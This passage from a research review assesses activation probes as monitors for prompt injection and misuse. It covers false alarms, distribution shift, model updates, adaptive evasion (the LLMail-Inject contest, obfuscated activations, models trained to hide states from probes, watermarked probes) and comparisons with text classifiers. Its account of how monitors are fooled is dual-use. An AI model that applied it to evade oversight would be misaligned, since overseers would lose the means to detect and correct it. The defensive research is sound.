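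Kale and Vishwanath list several other limits. All the data come from AgentDojo, and real traffic may contain other misleading cues. AgentDojo also reuses the same attacker account within each application, so a probe might partly respond to the account number or email address. The labels record whether the agent was exposed to an injection, not whether it obeyed. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the probe, and they assumed that the second check takes one second and never misses an attack.

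### What each false alarm costs

A warning is the least disruptive response, because the agent keeps working. In a session with 200 harmless tool outputs, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce two needless warnings on average. The main risk is that the agent ignores something the user wanted it to follow, such as the payment details on a genuine bill.

A second check takes time and money. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that had GPT-5 compare images of a resume's pages with the text extracted from it. Each check took about 25 seconds and cost 1.34 cents. If checking a tool output cost the same, second checks at the default threshold in familiar applications would cost about $4,200 per million outputs with the standard probe and $990 with the matched one.

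Sending less text to the second check can reduce that cost. Another of their detectors uses simple visual rules to look for hidden text and sends GPT-5 only the suspicious excerpts, which came from about 2% of resumes. It cost an average of a hundredth of a cent per resume. A probe that scores every token could similarly send only the highest-scoring passage, although the second check might then lack the context it needs.

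Refusals do more harm because the user loses an answer. Anthropic's jailbreak cascade refused 0.05% of production queries, or 500 per million.

A milder option is to let a less capable model answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The company expected the update to help most with everyday health and educational questions, such as interpreting lab results. For cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin with Fable 5.1 and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless work. These misuse classifiers may not be activation probes, but a probe that triggered the same response would affect users in the same way.

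Stopping the task is usually the most disruptive response to an alarm, because the user may lose everything the agent has done so far. If every alarm ended the session, a 1% false-alarm rate would end 87% of harmless sessions with 200 tool outputs. Keeping that share below 1% would require a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.005%, or one in 20,000 harmless outputs. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 independent harmless outputs without a single false alarm. Published tests of injection probes are far too small for this, so an operator has good reason to warn the agent or run a second check before stopping anything.

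### Who publishes false-alarm rates

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't appear to have published a false-alarm rate for an injection probe on live traffic. Anthropic publishes detailed attack results, but a test made up only of attacks can't measure how often a probe flags harmless text. Anthropic has also published refusal rates for its jailbreak cascade, and Google DeepMind has published test results for its misuse probes, but neither covers injection.

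The recruiting company hireEZ has disclosed more about its injection detectors. It uses both of the detectors described above in production. They compare a resume's visible text with its machine-readable text and don't use activation probes. Zhang and colleagues manually reviewed 285 of the resumes that at least one detector had flagged. They estimated that 86% of the cheaper detector's alarms were real, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%.

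Companies that run probes could publish the share of all tool outputs that their probes flag, which they can calculate without reviewing each alarm. If injections are as rare in tool outputs as they are on the web, this share is almost the same as the false-alarm rate. A customer could multiply it by the number of tool outputs its own agents read to estimate how many warnings or second checks to expect.

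## Do probes still work on new applications, new attacks and new models?

Probes usually do worse on unfamiliar data than their published scores suggest, and it is hard to predict how much worse. In the broadest test so far, probes scored above 0.99 AUROC on familiar datasets but between 0.83 and 0.92 on datasets they had not trained on. Changing the model can also break a probe. Compressing the model's weights rarely does much harm, but training the model further often does.

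An operator may face three kinds of distribution shift. The content may change, as when a probe trained on office email is used on source code or Swahili. Attackers may switch to a different type of attack. Or the company may update the model, so that the same text produces different activations. Some probes described in earlier sections missed more attacks in the very long prompts that Kramár and colleagues tested and in the new applications that Kale and Vishwanath tested.

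### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out examples from its training datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) argues that this makes the test too easy. Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections, attempts to extract a password, and harmless text. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text. A probe could therefore classify every message from the Enron email collection correctly just by recognising its source.

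Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents this. Fomin trained a linear probe on 16 datasets, tested it on the seventeenth, and repeated the process until each dataset had been the test set once. The table compares the resulting AUROC with the AUROC from the ordinary test.

| Model | Familiar datasets | Left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
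| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Each figure in the last column combines scores from 17 separately trained probes. The probes may score on different scales, so part of the drop may come from combining their scores. But the probes also rank examples poorly within single datasets. On BIPIA, which hides injections in emails, code and tables, the AUROC was 0.655.

The next table shows how often the Llama probe was right about each of nine left-out datasets at the default threshold of 0.5.

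| Left-out dataset | Contents | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 43% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 56% |
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables | 63% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 79% |
| Enron | Harmless office email | 83% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 91% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool outputs | 99% |
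| Dolly | Harmless instructions | 99.6% |

The probe flagged 17% of the ordinary office emails from Enron, which would be a serious problem for an email agent. The method that produced the excellent InjecAgent result caught none of those attacks on Qwen-3.5-2B. Small design choices also mattered. On Llama, reading the activations four tokens later cut detection on LLMail from 71% to 29%. The ordinary test doesn't reveal these problems, because every model scores above 0.99 on it.

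Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of the training data to test probes on unfamiliar types. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, because AdvBench and HarmBench are similar and training on one helps a probe with the other. Accuracy on indirect injection hardly changed (62.3% to 61.6%), which suggests that the other injection datasets had contributed little. On LLMail, accuracy rose by about ten points when the probe trained without those datasets.

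### Cues that identify the dataset

To find out what the probe relied on, Fomin trained another version on features from a sparse autoencoder. This separate network converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Ideally, each number stands for something a person can recognise, such as toxic roleplay or text about explosives. The list for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 numbers, of which about 47 are nonzero for a typical token.

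Fomin then measured how much of its weight in the probe each feature kept when a dataset was missing from the training data:

retention = the lowest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets)

For example, if leaving out one dataset reduces a feature's weight from 2.0 to 0.06, its retention is 3%, and the feature was useful almost entirely because of that dataset. Fomin found a feature with 3% retention. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention of 50% or less, as did 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B. Six of the 14 were active much more often in attacks than in harmless text, so comparing how often they were active in each would not have revealed their dependence on one dataset.

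These features don't explain the gap by themselves, since deleting all 14 left the AUROC almost unchanged. Information about the source is spread widely through the activations. A classifier could identify a text's dataset from its activations 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points overall. It rose by 21 points on LLMail and fell by 34 on InjecAgent, so some of those directions probably also help identify attacks. Six other fixes, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, gained at most 0.7 points.

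*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) identified two of the misleading cues more directly. GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased these to sound less like the original instructions, the probes classified at least 83% correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

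Each of these probes was trained on only one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless text, which probably made the problem worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, they caught between 8% and 29% of the requests in HarmBench and between 15% and 42% of those in AdvBench. Fomin's probe, which was trained on a broader mix of data that excluded both datasets, caught 45% of their requests on the same model. The training methods differed somewhat between the two studies, but the comparison suggests that more varied training data helps.

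### Existing guardrails on the same data

Fomin also ran three text-based monitors on these datasets: Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and Llama-3.1-8B prompted to judge each text. The table compares each monitor's detection rate with the Llama probe's, with the probe's threshold set to match that monitor's false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | False alarms | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injection | Extraction |
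|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 37% | 49% | 37% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 46% | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97% | 29% | 27% | 15% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 64% | 56% | 60% | 54% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 86% | 60% | 7% | 32% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67% | 63% | 65% | 63% |

On indirect injection, the probe has a clear lead at the two higher false-alarm rates, but at Prompt Guard's low rate it caught only 21% of attacks and Prompt Guard caught 37%. The summary of Fomin's paper nevertheless says that the probe leads all three monitors on these attacks. The probe also caught 88% of the InjecAgent attacks at a 3% false-alarm rate, while neither Meta product could process that dataset's tool definitions.

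The comparison gives the probe an advantage because Fomin set the probe's thresholds using the harmless datasets in the test. An operator moving to a new application would have to choose a threshold before knowing the false-alarm rate there. Of two other products, ProtectAI's detector caught only 8% of indirect injections, while Deepset's caught nearly all of them but flagged 82% of harmless texts.

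### Asking the model to classify the text

Prompted probing adds a short instruction after the user's message, much like the question in Anthropic's suffix probe, and can improve a probe's results on unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing tested it on GPT-4o in 2025. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) investigated which part of the instruction improves the results. They wrote suffixes ranging from an unrelated fact about the ocean to a request to label the message "malicious" or "benign". They trained a linear probe for each suffix on three open models and tested it on nine held-out datasets containing attacks.

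The table shows the average change in AUROC compared with no suffix, in hundredths.

| What the suffix contains | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| A request for a decision, with no set format | +2.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Classification by grammar | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
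| Classification by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classification as "A" or "B", undefined | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classification as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin conclude that the improved ranking comes from the classification format. The gains were largest on datasets where the probe had been weakest. On Gemma, the direction separating attacks from harmless text differed a lot between datasets when no suffix was added, and adding any of the suffixes made these directions much more similar.

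The choice of labels hardly affects AUROC but matters much more at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate on Llama, the average detection rate was 31% without a suffix, 22% with the labels A and B, and 51% with "malicious" and "benign". On Gemma, the rates were 18%, 35% and 42%. Qwen improved by only about four points with either pair of labels. An operator should therefore name the real classes in the suffix.

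The suffix adds little computation because the model doesn't have to process the message again. As the model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache. The system uses this cache to process the suffix, reads the activations, then discards the suffix's entries so that the model's reply is unchanged. The main suffix is 29 tokens long, so it adds about 1% to the processing of a 2,900-token prompt.

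David and Fomin tested attention, MultiMax and other pooled probes, and a suffix also improved most of them. But all their data were chat messages, so the results don't show whether a suffix would help detect an injection in a web page or command output.

### Other languages and screenshots

A probe trained in English may seem to work in many languages because the test is too easy. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes on English requests and tested them in nine other languages. The AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language when the harmless examples were ordinary instructions. When they contained alarming words, it was 0.99 in French, 0.93 in Hindi, 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu, and 0.56 in Amharic. A second model gave similar results.

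Poor machine translation may explain some of the drop in Amharic, but probably not in Telugu. A check that translated the prompts back into English rated the Telugu and Vietnamese translations about equally good, yet the probe scored 0.98 in Vietnamese. The test prompts were translations of the same 450 prompts used for training, so high scores like the French one don't show how the probe would handle new requests in those languages.

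One possible remedy is to read the layers where a model's activations are most similar across languages. In *OMNIGUARD* (2025), this gave an average accuracy of 86% in 53 natural languages and 73% in 20 ciphers.

There is little evidence on whether probes work on screenshots, apart from the banner tests described earlier. Li and colleagues tested one model on one collection of web tasks, and they call any conclusion beyond those a conjecture.

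### When the model changes

The meaning of the numbers in an activation depends on the model's weights. In the toy example from the first section, the poisoned email produced the activation (1.8, 0.4, 1.2) and a score of 0.94. If a model update changed the activation for the same email to (1.0, 1.0, 1.2), the old probe would give it a score of 0.65, which is below the threshold of 0.8, and miss the attack. The new activations may still separate attacks from harmless emails well, but a probe would need different weights to tell them apart.

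In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the same probes on the updated models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of tests, and fine-tuning a quantised model did so in 54%. After either kind of fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70.

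Updates degraded some types of probe much more often than others. Across all updates, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal information, 36% for probes that detect harmful requests, and 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Detection at a low false-alarm rate could fall sharply even when the AUROC fell only slightly. For harmful requests, the median AUROC loss was only 0.024, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by ten percentage points.

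Tsatsos (2026) reported better results in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The study took probes for harmful requests from four base models and applied them to each model's chat version and to a reasoning version trained on data from DeepSeek-R1. The AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. A rotation of that size has little effect in a simple mathematical model, where a probe keeps a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle. At 30° it keeps 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.90. On the reasoning models, the probes kept more of the separation than this formula predicts.

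The two studies may disagree because they read activations differently. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the bare prompt and chose a layer that worked well. Duan read activations at one token at the end of the chat format, just before the model begins its answer, and included six layers whether or not they were the best. Fine-tuning changes how a model answers, so it may affect activations at that last token most.

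Even in Tsatsos's tests, an operator couldn't have safely kept the old threshold. Of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, the probes flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Moving to a model with a different base is riskier. Tsatsos notes that Anthropic's sleeper-agent directions worked on other models with the same base, but not on models with a different one. Neither Duan nor Tsatsos tested a probe for prompt injection.

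### Keeping a probe accurate

Varied training data can greatly improve how well probes work on unfamiliar text. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), deception probes on the Gemma 3 models scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores collapsed when the writing style changed. The drop seemed larger in larger models. After training on varied styles, the probes averaged about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen, for both a 4-billion- and a 27-billion-parameter model, so the failures came from narrow training data rather than model size. Extra data doesn't always help, as the LLMail result shows, so a developer should leave one application at a time out of the training data and check whether each addition improves detection on it.

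The operator also needs a threshold that suits its own traffic. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Tsatsos set thresholds to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% in another. To aim for a 1% false-alarm rate, an operator can score 10,000 recent tool outputs and place the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. This works if real attacks are rare, but it doesn't show how many attacks the probe will catch. The operator can measure that by planting test attacks in the same kind of content.

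After a model is fine-tuned, an operator may be able to repair the old probe without labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and then applied the old probe to the converted activations. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, although Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70.

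In a smaller test, retraining the probe on the new model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. To retrain, the developer needs to have kept the original labelled texts, because the new model has to process them again. Labels that record whether a text contains an injection remain valid, because the text is the same. Labels that record whether the agent obeyed the injection have to come from new agent runs, because the new model may resist attacks that the old one obeyed.

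## How well do probes hold up against attackers who adapt to them?

Probes hold up poorly against attackers who can study them, and somewhat better against those who can't. In a public contest, entrants learned after every try whether the defence had caught them. On the data-theft level, 44% of the teams that tried eventually got past a probe. In a separate test, a probe caught only 7% of successful jailbreaks after the attacker had practised on a copy the attacker had made of it.

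Distribution shifts can happen by accident, as with the new applications and model updates in the previous section, but an adaptive attacker creates them on purpose and keeps searching until the probe makes a mistake. Many of the high scores reported for probes come from tests without such an attacker.

### Why evasion is possible

A linear probe scores an activation by taking a single weighted sum of its numbers. If the activation has 4,096 numbers, it can shift in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score, and the model's behaviour may depend on any of those directions.

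The toy probe from the first section flagged the poisoned email's activation, (1.8, 0.4, 1.2), mostly because the first number was high. But suppose the model forwards the inbox whenever the third number is above 1. Another email that produced (0.5, 0.9, 1.2) would also make the agent forward the inbox, but it would score only about 0.43, below the threshold of 0.8. The probe would miss it because it relies mostly on a feature that usually accompanies the attack rather than the one that causes the harm.

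Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attacks optimised with access to the weights can defeat probes and other activation monitors while the model still gives harmful answers. If every harmful answer required activations along one particular direction, an attack that fooled a probe for that direction would also prevent the harmful answer.

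The attacks also had limits. The better probes typically caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, so attacks that target only the model don't usually evade the probes by chance. When the model had to write database queries without triggering a monitor, more of its queries were wrong. Evasion therefore makes the model less accurate on difficult tasks. That may help against a user who needs a long and accurate answer about a weapon, but an attacker who wants the model to forward an inbox needs only one correct tool call.

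### What the attacker can find out

How easily an attacker can evade a probe depends on what they have access to. An attacker with white-box access has the weights of both the model and the probe, so they can privately compute how any text will score. *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections* (Rahman and Alouani, 2026) reports that detectors like TaskTracker are not robust to adaptive attackers.

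With black-box access, the attacker can't see the weights but can submit text repeatedly and learn how the monitor judged it. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) found that language models given this feedback can find conversations that a probe misjudges. These conversations were written samples rather than working attacks on an agent.

An attacker with no-box access gets no feedback from the monitor but may still know how it works. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often disclose how their monitors work.

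Outsiders normally have no white-box access to a closed model, because the company that hosts it doesn't release the weights. Whether they get feedback depends on how the product responds to an alarm. A refusal or a paused reply shows a user that some safeguard reacted, but not which one or how high the score was. Someone who plants an injection on a web page usually learns less, because a warning goes only to the agent. They find out whether the attack worked, but if it failed, they may not know whether the probe, the model or another safeguard caused the failure.

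Attackers can also open their own accounts and practise there. This gives them more feedback but lets the company observe them. In describing how it builds safeguards for Claude, Anthropic mentions an option to disable its computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse.

If the model is open, anyone can download it, train a probe on public data and practise evading it unobserved. The operator's probe may be secret, but a probe trained for the same purpose on the same model is likely to have a similar decision boundary.

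Someone who can train the monitored model has even more power to evade probes. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano et al., 2025) showed that models can be trained to hide their internal states from probes that weren't used in the training. An outside attacker can't train a hosted model this way, so the result matters more for companies worried that a model might itself learn to evade monitoring.

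### A contest between attackers and defences

TaskTracker, the probe that compares activations before and after the model reads a document, scored near-perfectly in its original tests, but Abdelnabi and colleagues had used fixed attacks that weren't adapted to it. Several of its developers then helped run a public contest where people could attack it directly. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 entrants submitted 461,640 emails in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025.

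Each entrant wrote an email to a simulated assistant, which ran on either the open model Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them. The entrant's email had to make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. On the fourth level, the message also had to include a profit forecast from another email.

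The organisers explained how the defences worked and pointed entrants to public papers and, where available, the classifiers' weights. After each submission, entrants learned whether the assistant had received the email, whether the defence had flagged it, and whether the assistant had sent the right message. They never saw the assistant's reply or the exact name of its email tool. Failed attempts carried no penalty.

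The table shows the results for the first phase. The second column covers the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini and counts each team once, however many emails it sent. The third column averages over all levels and includes only teams that eventually succeeded. The organisers measured false alarms later, on 1,000 real office emails from Enron.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average tries before first success | False alarms |
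|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (Microsoft's Prompt Shield) | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| Marking the emails as data (spotlighting) | 53% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 4% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 5% |
| All of them together | 17% | – | 10% |

TaskTracker was harder to beat than the text classifier but easier than the language model, which reads text and costs much more to run. The gap between TaskTracker and the text classifier may be partly due to their thresholds. The text classifier raised no false alarms on the Enron emails, so it could probably have used a lower threshold and stopped more attacks.

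The average of 159 tries also overstates how hard TaskTracker was to beat for most of the teams that succeeded. The standard deviation was 519, so a few teams probably needed a great many tries and most needed far fewer than 159.

When the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is a closed model, TaskTracker had to read the activations of a different, open model given the same email. An attacker then had to influence one model without triggering a probe on another. This may be easier than influencing a model without triggering a probe on that same model, because the attacker can exploit any difference between the two models.

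Getting past a defence and controlling the assistant seemed to be competing goals. In the first phase, the assistant called its email tool in response to about 19% of the emails that a defence flagged, but only 4% of those that no defence flagged. Part of this gap arose because some entrants sent harmless emails to see how the defences would react. But the defences stopped many attacks that would otherwise have worked. Of the roughly 24,400 submissions that made the assistant send exactly the message the attacker wanted, a defence flagged about 21,400.

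For the second phase, the organisers improved the text classifier and the judge's prompt, switched TaskTracker to activations from newer models, and blocked close variants of earlier attacks. Nobody beat the combined defences when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers made all these changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much TaskTracker had improved. The second phase also had fewer entrants than the first and about a quarter as many submissions.

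They later replayed the first-phase emails that had triggered the email tool. TaskTracker caught 76% of them when it read Phi-3's activations, 88% with Phi-4 and 95% with Phi-3.5. The Phi-4 and Phi-3.5 versions may be better, but the test was also easier for them because no first-phase entrant had been trying to beat them.

### A probe with a secret key

An ordinary probe uses a direction that already exists in the model's activations, so an attacker with a copy of the model can look for the same direction. Aremu and colleagues tried to prevent this with activation watermarking, in which they choose a direction at random and train the model to use it.

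A secret key determines a random direction, w. The company then fine-tunes the model so that its activations, h, point towards w when it writes a harmful reply and away from w when it writes a harmless one. Another part of the training keeps the model's choice of words close to the original. The monitor measures how well the two directions align:

c = (h·w) / (|h| |w|)

This is the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. The monitor averages c over the tokens of a reply, giving later tokens more weight because harmful replies tend to become more explicit as they go on. It flags the reply if the average is above a threshold.

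An attacker who knows the method can train a watermarked copy of the model, but will have to use a different key. Each key is a random direction, and two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity typically around 0.016 (1/√4096). Learning to avoid one therefore does little to help the attacker avoid the other.

Aremu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the system except the key, has the original open model, and can send unlimited prompts to the deployed one. The attacker can't query the deployed monitor or find out whether it raised an alarm. The watermarked weights must also stay private, because training builds the secret direction into them.

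The method was tested on Qwen2.5-7B with an automated jailbreak search. The ordinary version looked only for prompts that produced harmful replies. The adaptive version looked for prompts that also evaded a stand-in for the monitor: another trained probe, a copy watermarked with a different key, or a smaller text classifier. The table gives the share of harmful replies that each monitor detected at a 1% false-alarm rate.

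| Monitor | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 12% | 21% |
| Ordinary probe | 25% | 7% |
| Activation watermark | 32% | 63% |

Practising on a copy made the attack much more effective against the ordinary probe, but the same approach failed against the watermark. The result for the ordinary probe is the best evidence here that keeping a probe secret gives little protection once the model it monitors is open.

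However, the watermark did worse against the ordinary attack, which it detected only 32% of the time, compared with 63% for the adaptive attack. An attacker would therefore do better not to adapt, and the worst detection rates are 32% for the watermark and 7% for the probe. Both text classifiers also had higher detection rates under the adaptive attack. The adaptive search may have been weaker in general, or it may have left replies that were easier to detect.

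The share of adaptive attacks that got through also varied from 24% to 59% depending on the pair of keys. Searching for attacks that evaded four watermarked copies at once didn't seem to help the attacker, since 6 of the 16 attacks found this way got past a fifth key. With so few attacks, the true rate could be as low as 18% or as high as 61%.

The fine-tuning slightly reduced the model's abilities, by up to 2.2 percentage points on a coding test. A more important limitation is that the test assumes the attacker never learns about alarms. That assumption fits a company that records alarms silently and reviews them later, but not a system that blocks a reply whenever the watermark fires, because the attacker would notice the blocking. The paper also studies only misuse, so it doesn't show how well the method would work against injected instructions.

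### Which tests attacked the probe itself

Attackers in different studies adapted to different things, and a good result against one kind says little about another.

| Test | What the attacker adapted to |
|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues; Rahman and Alouani | The activation monitor itself |
| PIShield's own test (Zou and colleagues) | The probe itself, with full access |
| Aremu and colleagues | A stand-in that the attacker had trained or downloaded |
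| Blandfort and Graham | The probe's verdict on each sample |
| LLMail-Inject (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | The monitor's verdict and the assistant's behaviour |
| Gemini's automated attacker (Kramár and colleagues) | The monitor's verdict and the model's answer |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham and colleagues) | The whole system, including the probe |
| Gupta and Tembey | Only the model's behaviour |
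| Shade, the attacker in Anthropic's agent tests | Earlier Claude models, possibly without probes |

PIShield reports the result most favourable to probes. Zou and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model and the probe, and searched for injections that would both control the model and evade the probe. The probe still missed no more than 2% of these injections on any of four test sets. Zou and colleagues suggest that controlling the model may conflict with evading the probe, because changes that made the model more likely to obey an injection also made the injection easier to detect.

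But the search was short, with 100 examples from each test set and 100 rounds of optimisation, and the paper doesn't report how many of the resulting injections still controlled the model. A longer or better search might have succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past every detector it evaluated, even when several were combined. Those detectors weren't activation probes, so this weakness isn't unique to probes. The result is still a good reason to be cautious about a defence that has passed only its designers' own test.

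Anthropic says its internal probes are "harder to fool" because manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than manipulating its output. That may be true for outsiders who don't have the model's weights. Teams in the contest needed more tries against TaskTracker than against the text classifier, which offers some support for the claim. But Anthropic's human testers attacked the probe and the larger classifier together, so their results don't measure how well the probe would do alone.

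### From the laboratory to a product

An attacker in a laboratory often has only one monitor to beat and can fail unnoticed. On a hosted product, the injection has to get past the probe, persuade the model and pass any check on the tool call, and every failure may leave a record. The contest's defences flagged about half of first-phase submissions. At that rate, a team that failed 159 times before beating TaskTracker would have set off about 80 alarms. If these came from one email sender or one account, a company that counted alarms by source could have stopped the team long before it succeeded.

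This protection depends on someone checking the alarms, and on the attacker practising where the company can see. Someone attacking an open model can test attacks privately and send only the version that works. Attackers can also reuse attacks that others have found. When the contest's organisers replayed its emails, unchanged, on models that hadn't taken part, the attacks succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. No detector screened the emails in that test, so it doesn't show whether an attack that evades one probe will evade another.

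Running several kinds of probe may make it harder to reuse an attack that evades one of them. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) found that models trained to evade one type of monitor were still mostly detectable by other types. Retraining a monitor on labelled examples of evasion also restored detection, but an operator must first find the attacks its monitor missed. The study concerns models that learn to evade monitors, so its results may not apply to people who write evasive text. An operator could check this by giving its own testers feedback from the deployed probes and measuring how many attempts they need to evade them.

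## How do probes compare with classifiers that read text or actions?

A probe can rank conversations about as well as a medium-sized language model that reads the text, using roughly a millionth of the computing. The best language models catch more at a low false-alarm rate. Action classifiers, which judge what an agent is about to do, can stop a dangerous tool call whatever caused it, but they can't stop harm contained in the agent's answer. Probes and text classifiers make partly different mistakes, so combining them often works better than using either alone.

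### What each monitor can see

An attacker might add a line to a bill telling the agent that pays it to send the money to another account. A probe reads the activations that the agent's model computes as it processes the bill, so it may detect the planted instruction even when the wording is unusual or encoded, provided the model can decode it. But a probe will miss problems that the model doesn't recognize. If an agent deletes a shared database that it mistakes for a test copy, its activations may look just like those for a routine clean-up.

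A text classifier reads the words of the bill. It can catch the planted line if it recognises that kind of wording, and it works with any model, including a closed one. But it can't detect anything missing from the text it receives, such as a decision the agent hasn't yet written down. A small classifier may also fail to decode a message that the larger model can.

An action classifier examines the payment itself. It can block a suspicious transfer whether the cause was an injection, a misunderstanding or an agent that went further than its user wanted. It doesn't help when a user asks for weapons advice and the model answers, because there is no action to classify. It may also miss an attack that changes one detail of an action the user requested, such as the account number on a bill payment. Claude Code's action classifier never receives tool outputs, so it couldn't check that number against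 the original bill.

### Probes against language models

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (NeurIPS 2025) provides the most detailed comparison. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples, ranging from a complaint about negligence on a building site to an argument over where to have dinner. The researchers tested the monitors on about 6,500 conversations and documents from six other datasets, which included medical notes, posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

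The main probe read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and used attention pooling. The researchers compared it with language models prompted to classify each conversation as high or low stakes. The table gives the average AUROC over the six datasets. Two of the prompted models have a second figure because the paper reports different averages for them in different places.

| Model | Probe on this model | Prompted to classify | Prompted to reason first |
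|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.970 or 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| Gemma-3-12B | – | 0.908 | 0.959 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.916 or 0.877 | 0.901 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | 0.766 | 0.544 |
| Gemma-3-1B | – | 0.713 | 0.597 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | – | 0.960 |

The researchers also fine-tuned some of the smaller models on the same synthetic examples. The 70B probe beat the fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B and both one-billion-parameter models, but lost to the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

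At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the scores partly measure agreement with its labels, although human annotators largely agreed with them.

The results also differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On the attempts to provoke harmful answers, the probe beat every language model except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. On the mental health posts, it did worse than all of them, and the researchers don't know why. Single words could also cause errors. The probe rated a message about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

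The claim that the attention probe uses six orders of magnitude less computation is based on comparing about 16 billion operations per token for Llama-3.1-8B with 16,384 for the probe, which multiplies each activation vector by two lists of 8,192 weights. The ratio is about 980,000. The count seems to treat a multiplication and an addition as one operation for the probe but two for the language model. Correcting this would only halve the ratio.

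The count excludes the compute for the activations, which Llama-3.3-70B produces anyway. The saving is smaller as a share of the whole service's compute. An eight-billion-parameter monitor would add about 11% to the compute of the 70B model, and a probe avoids almost all of that.

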